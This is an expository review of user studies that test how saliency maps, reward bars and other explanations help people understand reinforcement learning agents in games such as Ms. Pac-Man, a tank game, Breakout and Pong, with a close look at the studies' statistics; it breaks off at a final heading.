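# User studies of explanations for reinforcement learning agents

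## What is explained, and how understanding is measured

Research on explainable reinforcement learning aims to make the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents understandable to people. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and acts in it. Reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error, giving it a numerical reward after each action and pushing it towards actions that bring more reward over time. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in and around the field. Explanations include heat maps drawn over a game screen, bar charts of expected reward, short video summaries, altered images and plain sentences.

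Testing whether explanations help people requires experiments with people. Typically, participants watch an agent, and some of them also see an explanation. The researchers then check how well each group can predict the agent's moves, tell a good agent from a bad one, or play alongside the agent. Such experiments are fairly rare. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found user studies in only 12 of 49 papers. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) names debugging and teaming as two practical uses for explanations. Debugging covers checking an agent before release and investigating failures afterwards. In teaming, people oversee an agent or work with it.

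### A Pac-Man player

In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player steers a yellow disc through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Eating a power pill temporarily turns the ghosts blue and lets the player eat them too.

For an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man, the state is the information it has at one moment, such as the screen image. An action is a move up, down, left or right. After each action, the game returns a new state and a reward. Researchers choose what earns reward, so agents trained in the same maze can learn to play very differently. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained one agent with +1 for every dot and another with −0.5 for every time step it stayed alive, so the second agent earned the most reward by dying quickly.

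The policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each state. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state, while a stochastic one gives each action a probability. To compare actions, many agents estimate a Q-value for each, which is the total future reward the agent will collect if it takes that action in that state and follows its policy from then on. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

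Suppose γ is 0.9 and each dot is worth 1. An agent that moves left eats one dot at once and finds no more, while one that moves right eats nothing for two steps and then three dots in a row. The Q-value is 1 for left and 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴, or about 2.2, for right. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value therefore turns right, away from the nearest food.

The agent has to learn these numbers. In Q-learning, a common training method, it corrects its estimate after every step:

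Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of each correction. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the old estimate and the new evidence. The Q-values for a small maze fit in a table, but a game screen has far too many possible states, so a neural network computes the Q-values instead.

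### Why such agents are hard to explain

The turn to the right looks like a mistake to anyone who considers only the next step, because the dots that justify it are still out of reach. In *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) give delayed reward as one reason few explanation papers at the time dealt with reinforcement learning. They also cite the credit assignment problem, which is the difficulty of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a reward, and training examples that cannot be treated as independent of one another.

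A reinforcement learning agent's decisions are harder to explain than an image classifier's. A photograph of a cat comes with the label "cat", so a researcher can ask what in the picture led the classifier to the right or wrong answer. Moves in Pac-Man have no such labels. Towers and colleagues point out that training maximises cumulative reward over a whole episode, so there is no separate standard for judging a single action. Walking into a ghost is a serious error for an agent rewarded for collecting dots, but it is the right move for an agent that loses reward by staying alive.

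### Kinds of explanation

Five kinds recur in the experiments:

- A saliency map is a heat map over the agent's input showing which parts most affect its output. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separates perturbation-based maps, which come from altering bits of the input and recording how the output shifts, from gradient-based maps, which come from the network's derivatives.
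- Reward decomposition splits a Q-value into separate parts, one for each kind of reward the agent expects. A Q-value of 6 for moving left might consist of +9 from dots, +2 from blue ghosts and −5 from the danger of being eaten, usually drawn as bars.
- A policy summary is a short selection of clips or states chosen to show how the agent behaves overall. The selection might favour situations that the agent meets often, or ones where it strongly prefers one action.
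- A counterfactual state is a slightly altered version of a state in which the agent would choose a different action, such as the same maze with one ghost moved.
- A rationale is a natural-language reason for an action ("I went left because the ghost was close"), whether or not it matches the computation behind the action.

Researchers call an explanation of one decision local and an explanation of the whole policy global. Policy summaries are global, and the other four kinds are normally local. Saulières adds an intermediate target, a particular sequence of interactions between agent and environment. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines local and global explanations. Scope matters when researchers choose a test, because someone who fully understands one decision may not know how the agent generally behaves,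 and knowing its general behavior may not be enough to predict its next decision.

### Mental models and the tasks that probe them

An explanation is supposed to improve a person's mental model, their internal picture of how the agent works. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a good mental model helps a user interpret, predict and mentally simulate a system, and know its limits. It need not describe how the system works inside. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refrigerator, whose controls people can master without knowing about the thermodynamic cycle.

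Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from interviews, think-aloud sessions, prediction tests or drawings. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, warn that each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare. Studies of reinforcement learning agents mostly use six tasks to measure understanding.

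The most direct way to measure understanding is to have participants predict the agent's next action. In Pac-Man, for example, a participant sees a game state and says where Pac-Man will go, and the researcher compares the answer with the agent's actual move. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) used this task with saliency maps, along with a matching task in which people judged whether a map belonged to the clip they had just watched. Predictions are easy to score, but predicting single moves correctly is weak evidence that someone understands the agent's behaviour over hundreds of steps.

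Some studies ask participants to identify the agent's goal, which covers a longer stretch of the agent's behavior. The researchers train several agents on different rewards, and participants pick the goal from a list. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used two agents in a simplified Pac-Man, one that won by eating the ghost and another that won by eating all the food. Other studies ask participants to describe the agent's strategy in their own words, without a list, and the researchers compare the descriptions with what they know about the agent's training.

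Choosing which of two agents to use tests a participant's judgement. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) included such a comparison for three pairs of Pac-Man agents, after a separate task on understanding individual agents. Finding a flaw is the task closest to debugging. The participant has to notice a known defect in the agent, such as an inability to see power pills. In a joint task, the person plays or decides together with the agent, and the measure is the pair's score. This is closest to practical use, but a skilled person may do well without any explanation.

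These six measures are objective, meaning that researchers can check participants' answers or actions against the agent's real behaviour or training. They still reveal a person's mental model only indirectly. Popowski and colleagues had 1,250 people predict how social media algorithms, which were not reinforcement learning agents, would rank pairs of posts. One participant was right 87% of the time by placing shorter posts higher, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. In total, 8% of participants reached at least 80% accuracy with a mental model that had little or nothing to do with the true rule. A good prediction score therefore shows that a person's mental model works on the tested cases, but that model may fail on others.

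### Self-reports, trust and effort

A self-report is a participant's own rating of understanding, confidence, satisfaction or trust. It takes very little effort to collect, and many studies use it alongside an objective task. In the study that combined policy summaries with reward decomposition, for example, participants described a Pac-Man agent's strategy and then rated whether the videos had helped them recognise strategies. Gyevnar and Towers accept such ratings as evidence of what people prefer, but they object when researchers treat good ratings as proof that an explanation works, because it might make people feel well informed without improving their predictions.

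Trust needs care because more of it is not always better. Trust calibration is the match between how much people rely on an agent and how reliable it is. Someone who follows every suggestion from an agent that is wrong a third of the time relies on it too much, and someone who ignores an agent that is nearly always right relies on it too little. An explanation that raises trust in both agents equally does not improve calibration overall. One practitioner interviewed for *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) described users who lacked the patience or background to follow an explanation and came to over-rely on the system.

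That depends partly on cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. The usual questionnaire for it is the NASA Task Load Index, which came out of the US space agency's research on pilots and other operators. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers then average the ratings, sometimes after weighting them by how much each factor contributed to the workload. The index relies on self-report. Response time is another measure that does not depend on introspection, but Gyevnar and Towers call it very noisy.

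### Comparing groups

A score is hard to interpret without knowing chance level, the score that guessing would produce. Towers and colleagues offered participants four possible goals, so a guesser would be right 25% of the time. A participant who guesses at four such questions has a 68% probability of getting at least one right (1 − 0.75⁴), so a few correct answers from one person are weak evidence of understanding.

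People learn something just by watching an agent, so scoring above chance is weak evidence that an explanation helped. A stronger test adds a control group that sees the agent's behaviour without the explanation under test. The difference between the groups estimates how much the explanation contributed.

In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one condition. Popowski and colleagues, for example, randomly assigned each person to one algorithm. In a within-subjects design, each participant goes through several conditions. All 100 participants in the study by Towers and colleagues saw all four of its explanation methods. A within-subjects design needs fewer participants because each person serves as their own comparison, so differences in skill matter less. The drawback is that what people learn about the game under one explanation carries over to the next. Towers and colleagues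 shuffled the order for each participant, which spreads this effect evenly but doesn't remove it.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly describes what produced the agent's behaviour. An explanation can have either property without the other. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a separate model. Researchers could build a similar system for Pac-Man by recording people's comments on their own play, training a generator on them, and connecting it to an agent. When the agent moves away from a ghost, the generator might print "I am getting away from the ghost". This explanation is plausible because a human player would have said it, but it is unfaithful if the agent moved to reach the dots at the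 end of the corridor and the ghost made no difference to its Q-values.

*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) notes that user studies can assess plausibility but not faithfulness, and that a merely plausible explanation may deceive people about how a model works. Testing faithfulness requires experimenting on the agent, for instance by removing a ghost that the explanation cites and checking whether the move changes. Satisfaction ratings mostly measure plausibility. Objective tasks do somewhat better, since a false account of the agent should eventually lead to a wrong prediction, though not necessarily during the test. If the agent is actually responding to an empty corridor, but ghosts and empty corridors tend to appear together in the chosen clips, a person who believes the explanation about the ghost will still predict well.

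### What people infer from behaviour alone

People form their own explanations of an agent before anyone gives them one. Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025) examined these spontaneous explanations in *Can you see how I learn?*. Participants imagined themselves as teachers and watched agents that were still learning, but could not intervene.

In the exploratory part, the researchers interviewed nine people, five of whom had encountered reinforcement learning in their studies. The participants watched a Q-learning agent find its way across a frozen lake in a small grid game and described what they thought was happening. The researchers separated the transcripts into 264 statements and grouped them by meaning. Four themes accounted for 127 of these: the agent's decision making (50 statements), its knowledge (36), its goals (23) and its learning mechanisms (18). Some participants attributed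 goals to the agent that it did not have, such as reaching the exit as safely as possible, although safety was not part of the reward. The set-up may have encouraged them to compare the agent to a human, since it appeared on the screen as an elf and one interview question was about what went on in its "brain".

The researchers preregistered the confirmatory questionnaire and ran it online with 34 participants. They replaced the elf with a cleaning robot that collected dirt and avoided vases, and added a robot arm that pushed a box of medicine across a table. The cleaning robot used a tabular learning method, and the arm used function approximation. Each participant watched an early, a middle and a late clip of each task. Ratings of learning progress rose from clip to clip. Participants thought the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the arm learned faster later, which matched the agents'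 reward curves, so people can roughly judge an agent's progress from its behaviour. The 816 written answers yielded 1,105 statements. Each theme had four subgroups, one of which was for statements that the agent lacked what the theme described, whether goals, knowledge, decision making or learning. Statements that the agent lacked knowledge had almost disappeared by the late clips.

The word "confirmatory" is slightly too strong. Thirty-four people, six clips and four themes multiply to exactly 816, which suggests that every participant was asked about every theme after every clip. The answers show what people say about the themes when prompted, but are weaker evidence of whether people would raise those themes unprompted. Participants had also read a briefing on the objectives and rewards, so their remarks about goals did not come from behaviour alone.

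Three members of the team, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), later reread the 816 answers for mistakes. They report in *Grounding Insight* that observers often mistook exploration for randomness or a failure to learn, overlooked gradual gains, and generally equated visible success with learning. The Q-learning update shows why that is a mistake. Suppose every estimate starts at zero, the only reward lies at the end of a ten-step route, and the agent happens to repeat that route. The first run changes only the Q-value of the last move. The second run carries some value back to the ninth move, the third to the eighth, and after nine successful runs the first move still has a Q-value of zero. An observer watching the start of the route would see no sign of learning, though the agent had learned from every run. Hilpert and colleagues propose to make this hidden progress visible with a signal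 they call Insight, a running average of the size of the temporal-difference error. In simulation the signal peaked at rewards, but they have not yet tested it on human observers.

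## Saliency maps and reward bars in a strategy game

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared how well people without AI training understood an agent when given saliency maps, bars showing a reward decomposition, both, or neither. The Oregon State University team published a longer account in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

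### The tank game

Commercial strategy games such as StarCraft II offer an enormous number of actions, and people watching them often miss the events that researchers want to ask about. The team therefore built a small game. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map, with a fort, town, city or another tank in each of the four quadrants. Some of these objects are friendly and some are hostile. At each decision, the agent has to attack one of them. It gains points when enemies are damaged and loses points when it or its friends are damaged. After destroying something, the tank moves to a new map with whatever health it has left. Its first attack earned 121 points, 21 for damaging a fort and 100 for destroying it.

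The 124 participants came from the university. The team excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course, but 97 of the participants had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours. A control group saw only the game, a saliency group also saw saliency maps, a rewards group also saw reward bars, and a combined group saw both.

All participants worked through the same 14 decisions. For each one, they looked at the map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote down why. They then saw the actual attack and their group's explanation of it, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. After the last decision, participants described how the agent worked and filled in the NASA workload questionnaire.

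### How the bars split a Q-value

Reward decomposition keeps a separate account for each type of reward c, and the accounts add up to the ordinary Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here Q_c(s, a) is the part of the Q-value that comes from rewards of type c, and the sum runs over all types. The tank agent used six types, covering damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. A separate small neural network computed the value for each type. The agent added the six values for every possible attack and chose the attack with the highest total, so the bars on the screen showed the actual values it used to choose.

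Suppose that the agent can attack a large or a small enemy fort, and that two of the six components are zero. With invented numbers, the others might look like this:

| Type of reward | Attack large fort | Attack small fort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy fort damaged | +70 | +40 | +30 |
| Enemy fort destroyed | +80 | +95 | −15 |
| Friendly fort damaged | −30 | −35 | +5 |
| Town or city damaged | −20 | −15 | −5 |
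| Total Q-value | 100 | 85 | +15 |

The agent attacks the large fort. The totals alone would show only that it prefers this action by 15 points. The components also show that it gives up some expected reward for destroying forts in return for more from damaging them.

The last column is a reward difference explanation, a term from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues. They also propose shortening it by showing only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. In the example, the disadvantages total 20 points, so the 30-point advantage in damage to enemy forts is enough by itself. Participants in the tank study had no such filter. With four possible attacks and six reward types, they had 24 bars to read at each decision.

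### How the saliency maps changed one object at a time

Many saliency methods for images alter individual pixels or patches. The Oregon State team altered whole game objects, because a fort with a few changed pixels means nothing in the game. For each object and each property, the procedure changed that property, ran the altered state through the network and recorded how far the value moved:

saliency = | Q_c(altered state, a) − Q_c(s, a) |

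The procedure made five kinds of alteration: it removed a tank, switched an object between friend and enemy, switched an object between large and small, turned a fort into a city or the reverse, or raised and lowered an object's health by 30%. For health, the saliency was the larger of the two resulting changes in expected reward. If the expected reward for damaging enemy forts is 70, and it becomes 85 with a healthier fort and 60 with a weaker one, the fort's saliency for health is 15. Each property had its own map, with colours running from black for no effect through red and yellow to white.

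The formula takes an absolute value, so the saliency maps don't show the direction of the change. A bright fort on the health map means its health matters, but a viewer cannot tell whether more health makes the fort a more attractive target. The tutorial compared the maps to where the AI's "eyeballs" fall, which is easy to grasp but wrongly suggests that the maps record attention when they measure sensitivity.

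The saliency group saw one row of five maps, for the action the agent chose. The combined group could see four rows of maps and also had the reward bars. The experiment therefore cannot cleanly separate the effect of combining two explanations from the effect of seeing extra maps.

### Scoring descriptions written in people's own words

The researchers scored participants' free-text descriptions using a rubric based on four concepts they wanted the agent to follow: acting consistently, maximising its score, attacking enemies rather than friends, and preferring large and healthy targets. Each concept was worth 25 points, with the last split equally between size and health. Participants could earn smaller bonuses for subtler observations, such as that the agent took future as well as present score into account, and lost points for mistakes, such as claiming that the agent tried to protect itself.

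Two researchers, one of whom had helped design the agent, separately coded a fifth of the answers and agreed on 90.2% of the coding. One researcher then coded the rest. The team tried several weights for the extra credit and deductions, and the choice of weights made little difference to the comparison between groups.

The combined group scored significantly higher than the control group (F = 8.37, p = 0.005). F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. Based on the published variance table, the gap was about 23 points, with a standard deviation of about 31 points within each group. This average effect is fairly large, but many scores in the two groups must have overlapped.

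The researchers then pooled the groups to examine each type of explanation separately. People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored higher than people who did not (p = 0.012). The difference for saliency maps was only marginally significant (p = 0.086). Calculated from the reported statistics, the advantage was roughly 13 points for reward bars and 9 for saliency maps.

Much of the 13 points may come from a single concept. Forty-six participants wrote that the agent maximised its score, including 36 (58%) of those who saw reward bars and 10 (16%) of those who didn't. The concept earned 25 points, so this difference is worth about 10 points on average. The coders also gave credit to participants who implied the concept by describing the agent as assigning scores and acting on them. Someone who has just seen 14 charts of expected scores will easily describe the agent that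 way. The participant has learned something true about the agent, but it is close to what the charts display and doesn't require much insight into the agent's strategy.

The saliency maps may have helped people notice that the agent behaved more recklessly when it was about to die. Of the fifteen people who noticed this, ten had seen the maps. This is weak evidence, because half of all participants saw the maps, so seven or eight of the fifteen would be expected if the maps made no difference.

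### Does the main result hold up?

The headline result compares two of the four groups, one of six possible pairs. Testing all six makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which is conservative, accounts for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of comparisons. Multiplying the unrounded p-value of 0.0053 by six gives 0.032, so the result is still significant at the 0.05 level.

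It is less clear that people needed both explanations together, as both papers' abstracts claim. With about 31 people per group and this much variation in scores, a difference between two groups has to reach about 15 points to be significant. If the bars add 13 points and the maps add 9, neither effect would be significant alone, but their sum would be. The published pattern is what one would expect from two modest effects that add up, with no extra benefit from combining them. An interaction test could check for such a benefit, but neither paper reports one.

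Another difficulty is that the analysis treated every participant as independent, even though the researchers randomly assigned an explanation to each laboratory session as a whole. Participants signed up for sessions according to their availability, and each of the 55 sessions had between one and six people. People in the same session heard the same tutorial and came at the same time of day, so their scores may be more alike than those of people in different sessions.

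How much this matters depends on the correlation ρ between people in the same session. With m people per session (2.25 on average here), the variance of a group's average grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Participants sat apart and worked on their own screens, so a large correlation seems unlikely. But even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce F from 8.37 to about 7.4 and raise the p-value, after correction for six pairs, to about 0.05. Without that correction, the result would remain significant even at a correlation of 0.5.

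Assignment by session may also have produced unequal groups. The percentages in the 2020 paper imply that 39 of the 62 people who saw reward bars were engineering students, compared with 24 of the 62 who did not. Engineering students might be better at working out how an unfamiliar system operates, but the effect on the scores was probably small. In the control group, studying engineering was correlated with a higher description score (0.25). If that relationship held in every group, the imbalance would explain about 4 of the 23 points. In the two groups with reward bars, however, engineering students scored slightly lower than the others.

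The evidence that explanations improved people's descriptions is reasonably good, and it is stronger for reward bars than for saliency maps. The evidence that one explanation works only when combined with the other is much weaker.

### An agent worried about hitting its friends

The reward bars also revealed a flaw in the agent. It appeared never to attack a friend when it had another choice, yet its bars often predicted heavy losses from damage to friends, even for attacks on enemies. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia". The predictions included losses from future attacks on friends that the agent would in fact avoid.

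The cause was its training method, SARSA. The name stands for state, action, reward, state, action, which are the five things each update uses. For every type of reward, the agent corrected its estimate as follows:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [ R_c(s, a) + γ Q_c(s′, a′) ]

R_c is the reward of type c just received, and a′ is the action the agent actually takes in the next state. Q-learning uses the best available next action instead. The difference matters because an agent in training sometimes acts at random to discover new possibilities. The tank agent did so 90% of the time at first and 10% of the time at the end of its 30,000 training games. Some of its random shots hit friends, and SARSA included the expected penalty from future random shots in the value of the current action.

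For example, suppose the next map contains one enemy and three friends, and the agent loses 100 points for hitting a friend. An agent that always makes its best choice attacks the enemy and loses nothing. An agent that acts at random 10% of the time hits a friend with probability 0.1 × ¾, or 7.5%, so its expected loss is 7.5 points. With the study's discount factor of 0.9, this lowers the value of the present action by 6.75 points. The researchers switched off random exploration after training, but this penalty stayed in the Q-values. It could also lower the estimated value of surviving, because a tank that lives longer meets more maps on which it might shoot its friends.

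Only eight of the 124 participants showed that they had understood this, and all eight had seen reward bars. If the bars had made no difference, the probability of all eight coming from the two groups that saw them would be less than half a percent. This result should be treated with some caution because the researchers chose this theme as one of four interesting ones from 18. The bars' success was also modest, since they displayed the symptom at many decisions and 54 of the 62 people who saw them did not mention it.

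The reward bars were faithful in the sense that they correctly reported the values the agent used to choose its attacks, but they were wrong as forecasts of what would happen to the trained agent. The tutorial described them as the agent's prediction of its future score, so a participant who trusted that prediction would have expected attacks on friends that never happened.

Juozapaitis and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the tank study, offered a remedy in 2019. Their method adds up all the components to find the best next action overall, then updates every component as if the agent will take that action. They proved that each component converges to its correct value for the best policy when the values fit in a table and training meets standard conditions. Reducing random exploration would not work as well, because comparing the chosen action with the alternatives requires good estimates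 for actions the agent would rarely take.

### Predicting the next attack

The results of the prediction task were much less consistent than those of the descriptions. Each map had four objects, so random guesses would be right 25% of the time. At four of the 14 decisions, at least three quarters of the control group, which saw no explanations, predicted correctly. One of these was easy because the map contained only one enemy. At another four, no group scored above 25%. Accuracy did not improve during the session, and each of the four groups was the most accurate at several decisions.

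Scores below chance suggest that people shared a wrong expectation. At the fourth decision, an enemy tank was threatening a friendly city. Many participants expected the agent to attack the tank, either to protect the city or because the tank had little health left. The agent attacked something else. It generally attacked tanks only when no other enemy was available, probably because none of its six reward types covered damage to enemy tanks. Only 19 people predicted the move, 13 of whom had seen reward bars. People who saw the bars did better, but only about one in five of them was right.

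At the tenth decision, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest on the map. Every member of the rewards group got this wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these participants needed the saliency maps to see how much the tank's own health mattered. Some members of the combined group reasoned correctly from both explanations, but the group as a whole did no better than guessing.

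The researchers cite the sixth, ninth and eleventh decisions as evidence of information overload. The combined group had the lowest accuracy at all three, and the control group had the highest. The comments fit this interpretation. At the sixth decision, one member of the combined group chose the wrong target after trying to weigh the tank's health, the enemies' health and whether each object was a friend. A member of the control group chose the right target because it was the enemy with the least health.

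The prediction scores alone do not show that the combined explanation harmed people. The combined group came last at three of the 14 decisions, and if the four groups were equally good at predicting, each would come last at about three or four by chance. The control group came first at those same three decisions, which is a little more unusual. For any particular pair of groups, a pattern at least this strong has about a 10% probability, but there are 12 ways to choose which group comes first and which last, so it would not be surprising to find such a pattern in one of them.

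The papers also report no overall test of prediction accuracy. Anderson and colleagues argue that combining results from such different situations would cancel out real effects. This is a reasonable argument for analyzing decisions individually, but the study therefore provides no evidence that any explanation improved prediction in general.

### Why describing and predicting came apart

The combined group described the agent better but, as far as one can tell, did not predict its actions any better. Part of the reason is that the rubric was based on four general concepts, three of which are little help in predicting which of several enemies on a map the agent will attack. Someone who knows that the agent is consistent, maximises its score and attacks enemies can rule out friendly targets, but most people would have ruled those out anyway.

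The fourth concept could even mislead. Participants earned credit for writing that the agent prefers healthy targets and lost points for writing that it prefers weak ones, but at the sixth decision the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. The member of the combined group who got this decision wrong had written that the agent attacks enemies with more health, which matched the rubric. The control participant got it right for a reason that would have lost points as a general description. The rubric measured agreement with the designers' summary of the agent, which had exceptions.

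People also had to predict an attack on a new map before its bars appeared, though they could see the bars for past decisions. Many tried to imagine the next bars. Over the 14 decisions, people in the rewards group did this 3.5 times on average, compared with 3.3 times in the combined group and once in the saliency group. The rewards group also referred to the current map less often than the other groups, in an average of 9.1 decisions compared with 11.6 in the control group.

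Imagining the bars is a sensible strategy, but it requires precise estimates. In the worked example above, attacking the large fort scores 15 points more than attacking the small one, so a person who understands the trade-off perfectly but overestimates the reward for destroying the small fort by 20 points will predict the wrong attack. Knowing which factors the agent weighs is enough to write a good description, but predicting its action also requires knowing how much each factor counts, and a small error in those weights can change the prediction when two actions have similar scores.

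### The effort of reading both

The evidence that the explanations took effort is firmer. People who saw reward bars rated the task as more mentally demanding than people who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007), and the averages differed by a little over half a standard deviation (g = 0.54). Anderson and colleagues left the control group out of this comparison because they wanted to measure the demand of the explanations rather than of the game, so the result doesn't show how much either explanation adds to the effort of watching the agent unaided.

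Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others. The combined group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. At every decision, its members took longer than the control group's time plus the extra time that maps and bars each added on their own. The additional rows of maps probably explain some of this, and the rest may come from having to reconcile two kinds of explanation.

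Explanations do not always increase workload. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), people who received explanations reported a significantly lower workload than a control group. This result is not directly comparable to the Oregon State one, because it averages all the scales of the NASA questionnaire, while the Oregon State result covers mental demand alone. Still, it suggests that an explanation's burden depends on its design and on how hard the task is without it.

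Later work also gives some reason to worry less about combining explanations. Researchers have added reward bars to video summaries, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) paired the bars with short clips of what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action. Participants saw agents driving a car on a motorway and had to work out which of two rewards, such as high speed or changing lanes, influenced each agent more. In an experiment with 115 people in separate groups, those who saw bars and clips answered 64% of the questions correctly, compared with 45% for bars alone, 42% for clips alone and 31% for a plain video summary. A second experiment, in which 49 people used all three kinds of explanation, gave similar results.

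Unlike the tank study, this one compared the combination directly with each of its parts, so it provides much better evidence that two explanations can be more useful than one. The task may have favoured the explanations, since reward bars relate directly to the question of which reward an agent values. In the second experiment, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last, although participants scored best with it, and one of the 26 called it "too confusing".

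## Saliency maps for Atari and chess agents

In the tank study, the researchers altered whole objects in a game they had written. Many other studies use old Atari games, where the agent receives only the screen image and the researchers have to decide which parts of it to change.

### Blurring the screen patch by patch

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, worked with agents whose network has two outputs. The actor gives each action a score, and a higher score makes the agent more likely to take that action. The critic estimates the total future reward from the current state. The researchers make a map for one frame as follows:

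1. They blur a small patch of the frame.
2. They run the network again on the blurred frame, leaving its memory of earlier frames as it was.
3. They record how far the actor's scores and the critic's estimate have moved.
4. They repeat this for every fifth pixel in each direction, stretch the results to the size of the screen, and colour the patches blue for the actor and red for the critic.

The frame measures 80 by 80 pixels, so one map takes about 256 blurred copies. The blurred image I′ is a mixture of the original image I and a fully blurred version:

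I′ = I × (1 − M) + blur(I) × M

The mask M is close to 1 at the centre of the patch and fades towards 0 away from it. Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring because a plain grey square would add new edges and colours. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, mostly makes its position less certain.

The saliency of a patch for the actor is half the sum of the squared changes in its scores u:

saliency = ½ ‖ u(I) − u(I′) ‖²

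If a blur changes the scores of three actions from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 1 and 2, the saliency is ½ (1 + 0 + 4), or 2.5. The critic's formula is the same but uses one number instead of several. One weakness of this measure is that a blur that lowers all three scores by 1 has a saliency of 1.5, even though the agent's choice depends only on the differences between scores and so hasn't changed.

### Agents that could read the answer off the screen

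Greydanus and colleagues built agents with a known defect to test whether the maps could expose a bad agent. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded a strong expert agent's most likely move for the defective agents and were random for the control agents. Both groups then learned by imitating the expert rather than by reinforcement learning. All the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

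Thirty-one students watched videos of a control agent and a defective agent playing Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They answered questions, watched the same videos with saliency maps, and answered again. The number who thought the control agent had the more robust strategy rose from 11 to 18, while the number who chose the defective agent fell from 15 to 8, and five couldn't tell either time.

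No group watched the plain videos twice, so part of the change could come from a second viewing or from being asked again. The paper also gives only the totals, which makes the result less certain than it looks from the percentages. If seven people switched to the control agent and nobody switched away, an exact test gives p = 0.016, but if nine switched to it and two switched away, p is 0.065. The answers to another question changed more clearly. At first, 21 students said that the defective agent mainly used the ball, and after seeing the maps, 21 said that it used the hint pixels.

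The test shows that people can notice an agent relying on something that clearly doesn't belong in the game. Ordinary flaws are harder to spot because they usually involve objects that the agent has good reason to use. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes one in Pong. The opponent's paddle is programmed to follow the ball, so an agent can learn to position its own paddle by watching the opponent's. The agent in the study scored well, and its importance maps suggested sensible reasons for its moves. A viewer would have no reason to worry about a highlighted paddle, but when the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, the agent could no longer even catch the ball.

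### Matching scenes and predicting moves

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* measured the saliency of objects instead of patches. For each object on the Ms. Pac-Man screen, the researchers painted over it with the background colour and subtracted the new Q-value of the chosen action from the old one. Unlike the tank study's formula, this keeps the sign of the difference, so an object counts as good for the agent if removing it lowers the Q-value and bad if removing it raises the Q-value.

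In the matching task, 40 participants watched five-second clips and judged after each one whether a set of three saliency-map frames belonged to it. Half of the sets did. Participants were right 61% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first ten trials to 65.5% in the last ten.

The paper also reports an area under the curve of 0.81, but this measures the group's performance, while the 61% measures individual performance. The researchers scored each trial by the percentage of participants who answered "match". An area of 0.81 means that a randomly chosen matching trial has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-matching trial about 81% of the time. Pooling 40 answers cancels out many individual mistakes. The maps therefore contain recognisable information about the scene, but individual participants often miss it.

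For the prediction task, one group saw three screenshots after each clip and the other saw the corresponding saliency maps. The map group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%. The difference isn't significant, and with 20 people in each group the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points in favour of screenshots to 9 in favour of maps. A large benefit from the maps is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible. The map group also had less information about walls and about which object was which, because the maps replaced the screenshots. The study didn't test the two together.

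The results differed between scenes, which the averages don't show. In one scene, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or carry on down towards some dots. In the screenshot group, 75% expected a left turn, and nearly all of them mentioned the cherry. In the map group, 60% expected Pac-Man to carry on down, which is what happened. A map should help in a case like this, because the agent's priorities differed from a human player's. The map group also did better in one other scene, and the screenshot group did better in a third. None of the three differences would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for ten scenes.

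### Keeping only what bears on the chosen move

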